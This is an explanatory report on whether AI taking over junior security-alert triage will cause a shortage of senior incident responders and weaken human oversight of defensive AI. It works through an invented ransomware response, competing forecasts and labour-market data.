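# The future supply of senior incident responders and human oversight of defensive AI

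## What do senior incident responders do, and how do people become one?

A senior incident responder is a computer security specialist who can lead the response to a serious intrusion without help. When an attacker is already inside an organisation's systems, the responder decides what to disconnect, what to keep running and when it is safe to restart. People usually enter the job through junior posts, where they sort security alerts, most of them false alarms. Security teams are now giving that sorting to AI systems, and several forecasters expect this to cause a shortage of experienced responders within about a decade. A shortage could also make the AI systems harder to oversee, because experienced people are best placed to notice the systems' mistakes.

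### The security operations centre

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from an American not-for-profit research company, covers arrangements for small businesses with no standing team, firms that sell the service to others, and centres responsible for a whole country. Crowley (2025) found in *SANS SOC Survey 2025* that a fully staffed SOC most commonly has 2 to 10 people, and that 79% of SOCs operate around the clock. Keeping one person on duty day and night takes just over four people working forty-hour weeks, so a team of ten has about two on duty at any moment.

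Security software raises an alert when it detects activity that resembles an attack. Nearly all alerts are false. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite a measurement at one large SOC that linked only about 0.01% of daily alerts to attacks. Alert triage is the first sorting of these alerts into false alarms and cases that need investigation. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a field study of a university's SOC, describes how an analyst reviews the alert, gathers evidence from security tools and logs, decides whether the activity is harmless or should go to someone more experienced, and records the result. Formal procedures cover part of this work, and the rest depends on local knowledge of the organisation's systems, users and recurring alerts.

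Many SOCs rank their analysts in tiers. Tier 1 does the triage, Tier 2 investigates the cases that Tier 1 escalates, and Tier 3 does threat hunting and forensics. Threat hunters search for intruders that no alert has revealed, which MITRE counts among the best ways to find attackers who slip past routine detection. Forensics is the reconstruction of events from the traces they leave on machines. SANS Institute's *How to Become a SOC Analyst* notes that experienced analysts can also become security architects, who design the protections around an organisation's systems and the barriers between them. Hunters and architects count as senior responders, as do the people who lead the response to incidents.

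Incident response begins once an alert turns out to be real. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes several parts of the work. Containment stops an intruder from spreading, for example by isolating a machine or disabling an account. Eradication removes the intruder's software and ways of getting in, and recovery returns systems to normal operation. When the institute issued the previous edition in 2012, organisations usually finished all this within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months.

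### A ransomware intrusion from first alert to recovery

Ransomware encrypts an organisation's files so that criminals can demand money for the key. In an invented example, a food wholesaler has nine hundred employees, eight people in its security operations centre (SOC) and one senior responder on call.

At 2:10 on a Tuesday morning, the junior analyst on shift receives an alert that a computer in the accounts department has run a command that downloaded a file from an unknown address. The analyst follows the playbook, a written sequence of response steps. The computer's owner opened an emailed invoice the previous afternoon, which fits an ordinary infection, and the playbook's remedy for that is to wipe the machine. Then the analyst notices that the same computer has logged in to a file server with the account of an IT administrator who is on holiday, and rings the senior responder. *Cybersecurity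 Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021), written for federal bodies by CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, calls for the full incident procedure when an administrator account is compromised, but not for common malware on a single machine.

The responder has to judge how far the intruder has got. From one login, the responder knows that the intruder holds an administrator's password, but little about which other machines they have reached. The responder pulls the login records from the server that checks everyone's passwords, looks for other computers that have contacted the same address, and works through the warning signs in CISA's public checklist, *I've Been Hit By Ransomware!* These signs include new accounts, unexpected remote-control software, tampering with backups and large transfers of data out of the network. By 2:50 the list of affected machines has grown to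 three office computers and two servers, and the responder doubts that it is complete. Nelson and colleagues call estimating an incident's magnitude one of the most challenging parts of the work. They warn that a superficial search can let an intrusion continue indefinitely on machines nobody has checked.

The responder must then choose whether to contain the intruder immediately or watch a little longer. Isolating the five known machines would stop the intruder there but reveal the discovery. CISA's checklist calls for isolating affected systems immediately, but also for coordinating the isolation by telephone. Attackers may be monitoring the company's communications, and if they learn they have been discovered, they may spread further or release the ransomware everywhere. These two pieces of advice conflict when a responder knows of some infected machines and suspects more. Waiting can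 also let the intruder gain more access. The responder allows thirty minutes for a wider search and meanwhile prepares to cut off every suspect machine simultaneously. After twenty minutes, a log shows someone deleting backups, a common step before encryption, and the responder stops waiting. If the first alert had been ordinary malware on one machine, any such delay would have been a clear mistake.

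What to shut down is partly a business decision. When several systems seem affected, CISA recommends taking the network offline at the switch, the device that connects the machines. It treats powering computers off as a last resort, because that destroys evidence held in memory. For the wholesaler, cutting the whole network at 3:10 would strand the lorries due to load at five. Two years earlier, a security architect put the warehouse on its own section of the network, with few connections to the offices. The responder can therefore propose closing those connections and keeping the warehouse running, at some risk that the intruder is already there. The operations director hears the proposal and the risk by telephone and agrees, but the ransomware encrypts two file servers before the connections close. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) requires the response firms it approves to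 understand the risks of the steps they recommend and explain the downsides, so that the customer can make an informed decision (*Cyber Incident Response Technical Standard*, 2023).

Deciding that the intruder has gone takes longest. Attackers often keep several hidden ways back in, and CISA's playbook warns that they can return to cleaned areas after a lax or badly organised clean-up. The team rebuilds the affected computers from standard copies, resets passwords and restores files from offline backups. On the sixth day a threat hunter, working without any alert, finds a scheduled task on a print server that contacts an address nobody has seen before. The senior responder reopens the investigation, holds back the systems due to return that afternoon and widens the search again. The responder declares the incident over after two more weeks without new activity. No test can prove that an intruder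 is absent, so the responder relies on criteria the company chose in advance and on a judgement about how thoroughly the team has looked.

Written guidance covers much of this work, though less than one might expect. Nelson and colleagues left detailed instructions out of their 2025 guide because the details change so often, and vary so much between organisations, that a single static document can no longer hold them. In *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025), CISA announced software that matches countermeasures to an intruder's methods, and described the lack of a clear understanding of how to contain and evict intruders as a critical gap. CREST, which examines and accredits security professionals, expects an incident manager to have spent considerable time on real incidents. The manager chooses the path of the investigation based on the information available and keeps re-evaluating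 it, changing direction completely if necessary.

### The career path and formation time

Microsoft says analysts in its own SOC typically move from Tier 1 to Tier 2, and then to Tier 3 or to incident response, management or engineering. Tier 1 analysts follow well-defined playbooks for mostly predictable incidents. Tier 2 analysts investigate organised attackers whose behaviour is harder to predict, and senior ones often shadow Tier 3 teams before moving up. UK Government Security's job profiles describe a similar progression, from a junior *Incident Response Associate*, who responds to alerts and follows procedures, to an *Incident Response Principal*, who needs expert skill in managing and investigating incidents. *Toss If Perishable* (Hahn, Cherry and colleagues, 2026), a study of SOC training, reports that senior analysts rely on playbooks less than entry-level ones do, and that analysts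 who cannot get past playbooks often stagnate and eventually leave.

Senior responders learned much of their skill through routine work. Microsoft tried several training methods and found apprenticeship the most effective. An apprentice watches an experienced analyst, then works under supervision, then investigates independently with support. Hahn and colleagues add that skilled analysts learn on the job to pick the traces of an attack out of raw data, and that written descriptions of how to do this are hard to find.

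How long it takes to become a senior incident responder depends on what counts as senior. Microsoft trains a new Tier 1 analyst in about 10 to 12 weeks. CREST looks for at least 6,000 hours of relevant work, which it equates to three years or more, from candidates for its registered intrusion analyst examination, a middle rank. TryHackMe's *How to Build an Incident Response Career* gives two to four years of experience for Tier 2 work, three to six for leading an investigation from start to finish, and six or more for large breaches. Employers in the survey behind SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) found expert roles, which require 15 years or more of experience, the hardest to fill.

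None of these figures comes from tracking newcomers over time. TryHackMe sells training, and the CREST figure is an entry condition for an examination. Still, the figures are close enough to support a working estimate of about six years for the formation time, the interval between a first security job and the ability to work as a senior responder. The minimum looks like three years. Hours matter as well as years. The student analysts in the university SOC worked 10 to 20 hours a week for one to two years, or 500 to 2,000 hours at fifty weeks a year, which is at most a third of the CREST figure. Crowley found that SOC staff most commonly stay three to five years, so a SOC that trains its own juniors probably loses many of them about when they could begin to lead.

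### Defensive AI and the three tasks of oversight

Defensive AI means AI systems that detect, investigate or respond to attacks. Some only gather the evidence for an alert and suggest a verdict, while more independent ones contain an intruder without human approval. Automatic containment is already standard advice, with or without AI. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider letting security tools quarantine malware or move an infected computer to an isolated network, and they recommend that human responders remain able to choose and perform such actions themselves.

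When a human is in the loop, a person approves each of the AI's actions before it happens, whereas a human on the loop watches the AI act and can intervene. At the food wholesaler, an AI with a human in the loop might have proposed isolating the accounts computer at 2:11 and waited for the junior analyst to agree. With a human on the loop, it would have isolated the computer immediately, so the choice between containing the intruder and continuing to watch would have been made before the senior responder was awake. That could have turned out well or badly, because the intruder would have lost one machine but would have learned that the company had noticed.

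Overseeing such a system involves three tasks. People supervise it when they judge its actions, such as whether it was right to close an alert as harmless. They correct it when they reverse or redirect its mistakes, such as by reconnecting a healthy warehouse server that it cut off. They take over when they do the work without it, because it has failed or an attacker has deceived it. An organisation's oversight capacity is the amount of AI activity that its people can competently review and, if necessary, do themselves. A junior analyst can reconnect a server once the warehouse complains, but taking over at 2:50, in the middle of the wholesaler's intrusion, would require the senior responder's expertise.

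### The forecast as a chain of claims

James Lyne, chief executive of the SANS Institute, a security training company, has warned that if too few practitioners learn foundational skills now, there will be no seniors and experts later. Cicero, in *Efficiency Today, Vulnerability Tomorrow*, asks where Tier 3 analysts will come from if Tier 1 analysts are no longer needed. This forecast consists of four claims, and evidence could count against each of them.

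1. Employers are hiring fewer juniors, and AI is one of the causes. Job advertisements, employment records and surveys of employers can test this, provided that they separate AI from other causes such as tight budgets.
2. Fewer juniors now will mean fewer seniors later. With a formation time of six years, a person whom nobody hires in 2026 is missing from the senior ranks from about 2032. The claim weakens if people reach senior work by other routes, such as system administration, if training becomes faster, or if existing seniors stay longer.
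3. Defenders will still need senior people in similar numbers. This fails if AI can make the decisions that fell to the wholesaler's responder, and it gains strength if attacks, or the AI activity that people must review, multiply faster than AI can relieve them.
4. Oversight of defensive AI will weaken when it matters most, during a fast attack in which the AI errs or stops working. The number of seniors is only part of this. People tend to accept an automated recommendation without checking it enough (automation bias), and they lose skills that they no longer practise (deskilling), so oversight could deteriorate even in an organisation that has all the senior staff it wants.

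## Who forecasts a shortage of senior responders, and on what grounds?

Most of the numbers in this debate come from Gartner, an American technology research and advisory firm. Gartner has published three relevant forecasts, but only one is about senior responders. Security executives, consultants and academics have also predicted a shortage, usually without saying how large it will be or when it will arrive.

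### Gartner's three forecasts

In *Security Skills Gap to Leave One-Third of Senior Roles Vacant by 2028*, an undated Security MEA article, the Gartner analysts Jeremy D'Hoinne and Pete Shoard predict that one-third of senior security operations roles will stay vacant for more than a year by 2028. They expect AI to reduce the need for entry-level staff, perhaps drastically. Fewer juniors would then gain the experience to become senior incident responders, threat hunters or red teamers (people who test an organisation's defences by attacking them), and employers would take longer to fill those posts. D'Hoinne and Shoard also expect reliance on generative AI to worsen turnover among seniors, which they describe as already high.

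They cite no survey or model, and they do not give the share of senior roles that stay vacant for more than a year today. Their wording also allows two readings. If a region's employers have 300 senior posts and 60 are normally open, the forecast could mean that 100 posts will stay empty for more than a year, or that 20 of the usual 60 will. The second reading would be unremarkable, because Gartner's *AI's Double-Edged Sword*, also undated, reports that senior posts in software development, recruiting and law already often take 12 to 18 months to fill.

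The forecast date of 2028 is early for the cause that D'Hoinne and Shoard emphasise. If a junior takes six years to become a senior responder, cuts in junior hiring in 2025 would not reduce the number of senior responders until about 2031. A severe shortage by 2028 would have to come mainly from turnover, rising demand, or cuts in junior hiring that began before AI could triage alerts well.

Shoard of Gartner predicts that 75% of SOC teams will see their foundational security analysis skills erode by 2030, according to *Can security operations ever be fully autonomous?* (Nation Thailand, 23 March 2025). The figure probably comes from a December 2024 Gartner report, *There Will Never Be an Autonomous SOC*, which the network provider Riedel Networks offers for download. Shoard argues that executives push for automation to save money, so analysts practise less and training programmes move away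 from learning on the job. Cybersecurity Dive reported that, at Gartner's 2025 security conference, Shoard gave the example of analysts who become worse investigators because they let AI write their searches for intruders.

Even if this forecast came true, there might be no shortage of senior responders. Shoard expects human expertise to become concentrated at security vendors and outsourced providers, so a typical SOC could lose its skills while the industry as a whole kept them. The food wholesaler could still call a specialist response firm, although other victims of the same attack might be calling it too. The forecast also doesn't specify how much skill a team must lose to count, so it would include both a team whose analysts have become slightly slower at reading logs and one that can no longer investigate without AI.

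Gartner (2026) repeated the 75% figure at its security conference in June, about fifteen months after Shoard's article. AI security tools changed a great deal in that time, so a figure based on regular measurement would probably have changed at least a little.

The broadest forecast, in *AI's Double-Edged Sword*, is that half of enterprises across the economy will face irreversible skill shortages in at least two critical job roles by 2030. Gartner attributes this to unchecked automation, declining accuracy of generative AI, and wage suppression. The article does not mention security roles, so it supports a forecast about incident responders only by analogy. Declining accuracy is also a doubtful cause, since newer models have generally been more capable than the ones they replaced. And nobody could confirm in 2030 that a shortage was irreversible, because employers might still reverse it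 later.

### Gartner's methods and record

Gartner calls its predictions "strategic planning assumptions", meaning statements that managers should build into their plans. In its standard disclaimer, printed with *SOC Model Guide* (Ahlm, Schneider and Shoard, 2023), Gartner describes its research as opinion rather than fact. It gives no probability for any of the three forecasts and publishes no method with them.

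A Gartner research note from October 2025, republished by the security vendor Sangfor, gives some idea of how the analysts work. It draws on hundreds of interactions with organisations that were considering or evaluating AI for their SOCs, and on vendors' product demonstrations and customer case studies. Gartner probably learns early from these conversations what security managers are worried about. But the organisations are not a random sample, and it is hard to see how such conversations could yield a figure like 75% for the end of the decade. Gartner also runs surveys. In one from December 2025, reported by HR Grapevine (2026), 40% of 110 human resources leaders said their organisations had eliminated outdated roles, but that survey asked about changes already made, across many kinds of work.

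Other Gartner forecasts for the same years differ. In March 2024, Gartner (2024) predicted that generative AI would "collapse the skills gap" by 2028, because half of entry-level security positions would no longer need specialised education. D'Hoinne and Shoard predict that the skills gap in security operations will worsen by 2028. Both could be right if AI made it easier to start a security career but harder to progress in one, though Gartner did not mention that possibility in its 2024 announcement.

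Gartner's more recent forecasts describe changing jobs more than disappearing ones:

- Organisations that use AI effectively in their SOCs will have 30% fewer incidents that need human attention by 2028, according to Gartner (2026), and analysts will begin to supervise more and respond less.
- Security operations teams will have 50% more engineers than analysts by 2028, in a Gartner report that the vendor page Strike48's *The Roles Required for the AI-Enabled SOC* quotes.
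- Through 2027, 90% of successful AI projects in security will automate tasks and support staff rather than replace whole roles. This comes from a January 2026 report by Shoard and D'Hoinne, summarised in Strike48's *The Hidden Costs of AI-Driven Security Operations (And How to Avoid Them)* (2026).
- Security teams will need more people despite the productivity gains, as Gartner's Peter Firstbrook told the June 2026 conference.

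If these forecasts hold, many juniors will keep their jobs, so a shortage of seniors would need another cause. Shoard and D'Hoinne suggest one in their January report: tools that automate triage leave junior analysts with fewer chances to learn how to investigate. A SOC could then employ as many juniors as before and still produce fewer seniors, which counts of junior jobs would not show.

Gartner's older staffing forecasts are difficult to check. Campus Technology's *Gartner Predicts 1 in 4 Cybersecurity Leaders Will Leave the Field* (2023) reported two forecasts for 2025. Career histories could in principle show whether a quarter of leaders left the field. The other forecast was that lack of talent or human failure would cause half of major data security incidents, but "human failure" could include almost any breach that began with an employee opening a malicious email.

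Gartner benefits when security managers expect disruption, because its clients pay for guidance through change. It says third parties do not influence its research, and its warnings about lost skills do not favour companies that sell AI as a substitute for analysts. But vendors choose which reports to distribute. Strike48 follows its summary of the January report with the argument that AI agents need a unified view of an organisation's data, which is what Strike48 sells.

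### Forecasts from practitioners and academics

*AI and Challenges in Workforce Development* (Venables, 2026) gives one of the fullest accounts of how a shortage could develop. Phil Venables, formerly Google Cloud's security chief and later an investor in security start-ups, expects many organisations to change from a pyramid, with a large base of entry-level staff, to a diamond, with most people in the middle, as AI takes over routine work at the bottom. Those in the middle would have to check AI output and solve the difficult problems that remain, while the need for senior people would stay the same or cover a wider range of skills.

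A diamond-shaped department has difficulty replacing its mid-level staff. Suppose a security department has 40 mid-level staff who each stay eight years, and ten juniors who each take four years to reach the middle. It needs five new mid-level staff a year, but its juniors supply at most two or three. The department must then train juniors about twice as fast or recruit from other employers, and Venables points out that employers cannot all fill their mid-level jobs by poaching from each other.

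Venables's prediction of a severe "talent break" in three to five years refers only to one of two professional services firms that Venables came across in 2025. Both were automating the routine work their juniors had learned on. One knew of the risk and was doing little about it, while the other had begun new forms of apprenticeship. Venables thinks the first may well suffer the break and the second probably will not. For the wider economy, Venables warns only of a skills crisis "in a few years". Two firms are thin evidence for a general forecast, and the talent break prediction is conditional on what employers do.

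In *Artificial Intelligence and Entry-Level Cybersecurity Jobs*, a column for the professional association ISACA, Ross (2025) asks where people with five years of experience will come from in five years' time. Ross offers an explanation, based on experience of recruiting graduates, for why employers would cause a shortage that will hurt them. A graduate's salary is an investment, and by the time it pays off, the graduate can earn more elsewhere. An AI tool that does the same work may pay for itself immediately. Each employer therefore has a reason to leave training to others, but if most do, all will later compete for the same few experienced people.

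Cicero, chief marketing officer of the security company Security Risk Advisors, expects senior staff to retire without qualified successors, since their knowledge comes from thousands of hours of real work, but gives no number or date. As evidence of strain, Cicero cites a 2025 survey by ISC2, a membership body that certifies security professionals, in which 59% of teams reported critical or significant skills needs, up from 44% a year earlier. The skills most in demand were AI and cloud security, so the increase may reflect a need for new skills more than a lack of experienced staff. The RSA Conference published Cicero's article but does not endorse its contents.

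Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) argue in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that if AI does all the basic vulnerability scanning, ticket triage and log analysis, the security industry loses the work that trains its future experts. The newcomers who remain could operate powerful tools but would not know enough to find out why a tool had failed or to solve an unfamiliar problem. The paper draws on *Ironies of Automation* (1983), in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that the first people to monitor an automated system rely on skills they acquired by doing the work manually. Later generations would not have those skills.

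This version of the forecast has the least obvious commercial motive, but it too rests on reasoning. Happe and colleagues cite studies from fields such as medicine as evidence of a general risk of deskilling. They present the loss of the training pipeline as a possibility and don't estimate how large it would be or when it would happen.

Two other forecasts draw on labour-market data. *The Bench You'll Need in Three Years Depends on Decisions You Make* (Saurabh, 2026) cites a fall of about 25% in advertisements for security analysts between 2022 and 2024, and predicts fewer mid-level candidates in three years. That horizon suits mid-level staff better than senior responders, who take longer to train. Saurabh runs AirMDR, which sells AI-based detection and response, and so has a commercial interest in the automation that the article warns about. This gives some weight to the article's advice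 that buyers ask security vendors whether they still train juniors. *Workforce shortages set to plague cyber security sector ahead of 2030* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the workforce analytics company Draup expects open security roles to outnumber experienced professionals until at least 2028. Draup's analysts also say that AI is creating jobs, so their forecast is partly about rising demand.

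### The opposing forecast

*Why This is the Year Roles Start to Re-Platform*, a July 2026 article on ISC2's website, is the clearest statement that junior work will survive. Writing in a personal capacity, Gerhard Kessel, a security practitioner with more than twenty years' experience, predicts that entry-level roles "will not disappear, but they will evolve". Juniors would stop filtering alerts and instead supervise AI models, check their output and run simulations. Kessel also cites ISC2's survey, in which more than 70% of security professionals said that AI would create demand for more strategic and specialised roles.

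This view is somewhat plausible because occupations have often outlasted the tasks that once defined them. Kessel also has good reason to think employers will want to keep training people, since organisations need experienced staff who can tell a real breach from a misconfiguration, and AI that acts on a wrong judgement spreads the mistake quickly. The survey is weaker support because its respondents already work in security, and their optimism about specialised roles is little evidence that employers will hire beginners.

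Kessel also concedes much of the pessimists' case, describing a "collapsing apprenticeship model", accepting that total headcount may fall, and saying that entry-level work will demand more formal training and mentoring. If entry-level posts become fewer and harder to get, fewer people will start working towards senior responder roles, even though entry-level posts still exist. Gartner was more optimistic on this point in 2024, forecasting that AI would lower the educational requirements for half of those posts.

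These forecasters disagree about how people learn. A junior analyst who triages by hand learns what is normal on a network, which Venables considers essential to judgement. Kessel and Cicero both want juniors to check AI output instead, and Cicero expects this work to develop deep technical judgement. If they are right, automating triage need not cause a shortage. But if checking an AI's verdict teaches much less than reaching one, junior employment could look healthy for years while the reformed jobs produce few people who can lead a response. None of these forecasters offers a study comparing the two kinds of training.

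| Forecaster | Number and date | Main grounds | Interest in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | Three percentages or fractions, due in 2028 and 2030 | Analysts' reasoning and client contact, with no published method | Sells advice to technology managers |
| Venables | Three to five years for one firm, none for security as a whole | Professional experience and two firms | Former security chief, later an investor in the sector |
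| Cicero | None | Reasoning and a skills survey | Markets a security company |
| Happe and colleagues | None | Reasoning and studies from other fields | University researchers |
| Saurabh | Three years, with no size | Job advertisements | Sells AI-based security services |
| Hollingworth, on Draup | Until at least 2028 | Labour-market analysis | Draup sells workforce data |
| Kessel | None | Professional experience and a survey | Practitioner, published by a body that sells certification |

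### Earlier claims of a global shortage

Security has been short of experts for years. Happe and colleagues cite an ISC2 estimate that the world lacks 4.7 million of them, and suggest that AI could make this worse. Ross lists four estimates of the shortage: 2.8 million from the Global Cybersecurity Forum and Boston Consulting Group, 3.5 million from the publisher Cybersecurity Ventures, four million from the World Economic Forum and 4.8 million from ISC2. The highest is about 70% above the lowest. All four circulated between August 2024 and April 2025, so growth over time cannot explain the difference. Ross concludes that nobody knows the exact number.

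Some of the disagreement probably comes from counting different things. Cybersecurity Ventures describes its figure as unfilled positions. ISC2 surveys practitioners to estimate a "workforce gap", the number of additional people organisations would need to protect themselves properly. A company that would like five more analysts but has the budget for one adds five to that gap but only one to a count of vacancies. Reports often describe both as unfilled jobs, which leads readers to expect millions of openings that no employer has advertised.

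The totals also combine all levels of experience, whereas the current forecast is of too few seniors and, at least for a while, too many applicants for junior posts. In ISC2's 2024 survey, as ASIS International reported, more than 30% of participants said their security teams had no entry-level professionals. The survey question closest to the subject asked about missing skills, and 25% named incident response, behind AI, cloud computing and zero trust, a network security approach. Ross compares the number of people who hold various certificates with the demand for them and finds a surplus only at entry level. But Ross had no published figure for entry-level demand and used a personal guess.

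Some people inside the industry dispute the headline numbers. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute told the 2026 RSA Conference that talk of millions of unfilled jobs misses the more fundamental problem, which is skills rather than headcount. SANS sells training, so it has a commercial interest in that diagnosis, just as bodies that sell certificates have an interest in a large workforce gap. Daniel Kennedy, who runs an annual security survey at S&P Global, disputes that there is an across-the-board skills gap. In TechTarget's *Cybersecurity expertise gaps*, he reports that security managers were unable to investigate 43% of their alerts, a share that has stayed consistent over the years. A worsening shortage might have raised that share, although better tools could have hidden the effect.

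Sam Olyaei, then a Gartner analyst, complained that one-sided statistics about the talent gap distract companies from things they can control, such as how they write job advertisements. CIO Dive reported that 61% of businesses struggled to hire security professionals, which Olyaei blamed partly on narrow job descriptions and inconsistent titles. The same job can be called security engineer at one company and security architect at another. Inconsistent titles would also affect any check of whether one-third of senior roles are vacant in 2028, because the result would depend on which titles the researchers counted as senior, and D'Hoinne and Shoard do not list them.

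## Is junior hiring in cybersecurity shrinking, and is AI the cause?

US employers are probably hiring fewer junior security staff than in 2023, and AI is probably one of several causes. The evidence for both judgements is indirect. Job advertisements cover security specifically but do not show who was hired. Payroll records track employment, but the main studies using them group security analysts with many other occupations. Surveys cover both security and AI, but they collect opinions.

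### Job advertisements

CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) has the most detailed US count. CyberSN, a staffing firm, takes listings from a job data provider, removes duplicates and sorts each one by the work it describes instead of its title. It counted 235,786 security postings from January to September 2026, the lowest total for those months in its four years of data and 26.4% below 2025. But 2025 was unusually strong, and the fall since 2024 was only about 4%, according to Zorz (2026), in *The cyber talent shortage*. The decline seems to have stopped, since quarterly totals in the first three quarters of 2026 were within 1.5% of one another, according to Coker (2026), in *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low*.

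A comparison with 2023 is more useful for judging the supply of future senior responders, because some kinds of security work fared much better than others. Every row below except the first is approximate, calculated by multiplying CyberSN's totals by its published shares.

| Kind of work | Jan–Sep 2023 | Jan–Sep 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All security postings | 273,498 | 235,786 | −14% |
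| Defence (running and monitoring security controls) | 129,000 | 98,000 | −24% |
| Response | 11,200 | 8,500 | −24% |
| Planning, including security architects | 20,800 | 17,200 | −17% |
| Management | 25,200 | 23,100 | −8% |
| Governance, risk and compliance | 25,700 | 34,900 | +36% |

Defence and response, where people learn to investigate intrusions, shrank by about a quarter. Compliance work, which deals with auditors and regulators, grew by more than a third.

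Entry-level openings are also concentrated in compliance. CyberSN classes 9.5% of all 2026 postings as entry level, but only 7.3% in defence against 24.1% in compliance. Compliance therefore has roughly 8,400 entry-level postings and defence 7,100, although defence has nearly three times as many postings overall. Zorz attributes much of the growth in compliance to privacy and cybersecurity attorneys, so some of its entry-level postings are presumably for law graduates. Few people who take entry-level compliance jobs will ever investigate an intrusion, so a total of entry-level security jobs overstates how many people are starting towards senior response work. CyberSN does not compare the entry-level share with 2025, so it is unclear whether that share has been falling.

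The AI Workforce Consortium, an industry group founded by Cisco, found growth over a period when CyberSN found decline. Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that security postings across the G7 countries grew 9.5% between October 2025 and March 2026, compared with the same months a year earlier. CyberSN's American count for October to December 2025 was about 72,000, down from 93,000 a year before, and its counts for January, February and March 2026 were also lower than in 2025. The United States has the largest economy in the G7, so the other six countries would have needed very fast growth to offset the American decline. Much of the gap more likely comes from the data, since the consortium used listings from the recruitment firms Indeed and Cornerstone. Because two large counts can show the market moving in opposite directions, a difference of a few percentage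 points in either one means little.

According to the consortium's figures, reported in Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year*, postings with a senior title grew 65.0% over the same six months. Postings with a junior title grew 5.9%, after falling 0.6% in the previous half-year, so employers were advertising slightly more junior-titled jobs than a year earlier.

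Only about 6.7% of G7 security postings have "senior" in the title, and about 0.7% have "junior". If those shares describe the latest six months, the junior share was also about 0.7% a year earlier, while the senior share rose from about 4.4%. The growth in senior titles would then have come almost entirely from jobs that previously had neither label, and some employers may just have added "senior" to a title they already used. SOC analyst, a common first job, accounts for 12% of postings, many of which probably say neither "junior" nor "senior". The consortium's explanation is that employers ask for senior skills even in jobs they call entry level, which would not show up in a count of titles.

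EconoTimes' *Canadian Cybersecurity Postings Rise as Junior Share Falls to 1.5%* (2026) reports that the Canadian Cybersecurity Network labelled 11 of 728 postings as junior or entry level in the third quarter of 2026, down from about 27 of 663 in the second. These counts are small, and the network warns that it widened its coverage and changed its screening rules during the year, that one job may appear several times, and that it infers seniority from the wording of each advertisement. Wider coverage could explain a lower junior share, but it should not have reduced the number of junior postings. The new screening rules or ordinary quarterly variation might explain that drop. The network expects its first complete count under the new coverage in the fourth quarter.

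None of these sources counts hires. An employer may advertise a job and then freeze it, fill five posts from one advertisement, or recruit a former intern without advertising. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, a payroll study from Stanford University, caution that generative AI may lead employers to post more jobs with less intention of filling them. In that case, a steady number of advertisements could hide a fall in hiring.

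### What employers and security staff report

Three surveys from 2026 asked security people about AI and jobs, and their headline figures range from 16% to 56% depending on the question.

The lowest figure for headcount cuts, 16%, comes from a survey of 947 people by the SANS Institute and its certification arm, GIAC. More than half of the respondents were in North America. Most were security leaders, and the rest worked in human resources or did both jobs. Far more of them said that AI was already affecting the size or structure of their organisation's security team (74%) or that manual analysis took less time (49%).

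Among organisations where roles had changed, 32% reported reductions in SOC and security analysts, 26% in threat intelligence analysts and 22% in incident responders. SANS describes all of these as entry-level positions. That is true of many analysts, but incident responders often have several years' experience, so some of the cuts probably affected people on their way to senior posts. The percentages cover only organisations where roles had changed, not all employers.

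The same survey found that 27% of respondents considered expert roles the hardest to fill, compared with 4% for entry-level roles, and that 55% of senior hires took six months or longer. This is good evidence that employers struggle to find experienced people. It is much weaker evidence about junior hiring, since entry-level posts could be easy to fill because employers offer few of them or because many people apply.

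ISC2 (2026) surveyed 856 security professionals in May, all of whom used AI in their jobs. 56% said AI had reduced the need for entry-level roles and 53% said it was creating new entry-level opportunities, so at least 9% must have agreed with both statements. Both can be true if, as Kessel predicts, juniors move from sorting alerts to checking AI output. Nearly two-thirds of respondents said they were spending more time on such checking. But the survey did not establish whether there are as many new jobs as old ones, or whether a beginner could get one.

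The highest figure for actual cuts comes from a survey by Barracuda, a company that sells security products. *AI is taking cybersecurity jobs at junior and experienced levels alike* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 56% of respondents had seen workforce reductions linked to AI, evenly divided between entry-level and higher-level roles. The survey covered 2,000 IT and security decision-makers in 16 countries, according to Information Age's *AI is killing off entry-level cybersecurity jobs* (2026). Among the 200 Australian respondents, 64% reported reductions, 45% in entry-level jobs and 33% in senior ones, so at least 14% must have seen both. Cuts appear to fall more heavily on junior roles in Australia than in the global sample, although 200 people is a small group.

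The wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap between 16% and 56%. Barracuda asked whether AI had affected security headcount "at all", so a company of thousands that left one post unfilled could answer yes. SANS listed headcount reduction as one of several possible effects of AI. The samples also differ, since Barracuda included general IT managers.

More important, these answers reflect what respondents believe about causes, and they may be wrong. A manager who loses two analysts in a budget round may hear from executives that AI has made them unnecessary, and repeat this in a survey. Executives have some reason to prefer that explanation, since it suggests the company is modernising rather than short of money. Managers are also likely to miss some of AI's effects. If a team has stopped replacing its juniors because its tools now triage alerts, its manager may not think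 of that as a cut.

### Payroll and résumé records

Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured employment directly, using monthly records from the payroll company ADP. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how far a language model could do or speed up their tasks, and divided them into fifths.

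Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. In the other three fifths it grew about 10%. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs in 2022, there are now 89, which is 19% fewer than the 110 there would be if those jobs had kept pace. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

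Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the gap comes from employers hiring fewer newcomers. Young people in exposed jobs did not leave or lose them more often than others, and departures fell. This pattern matches the shortage forecast, and it would be hard to see from inside a company because nobody gets laid off.

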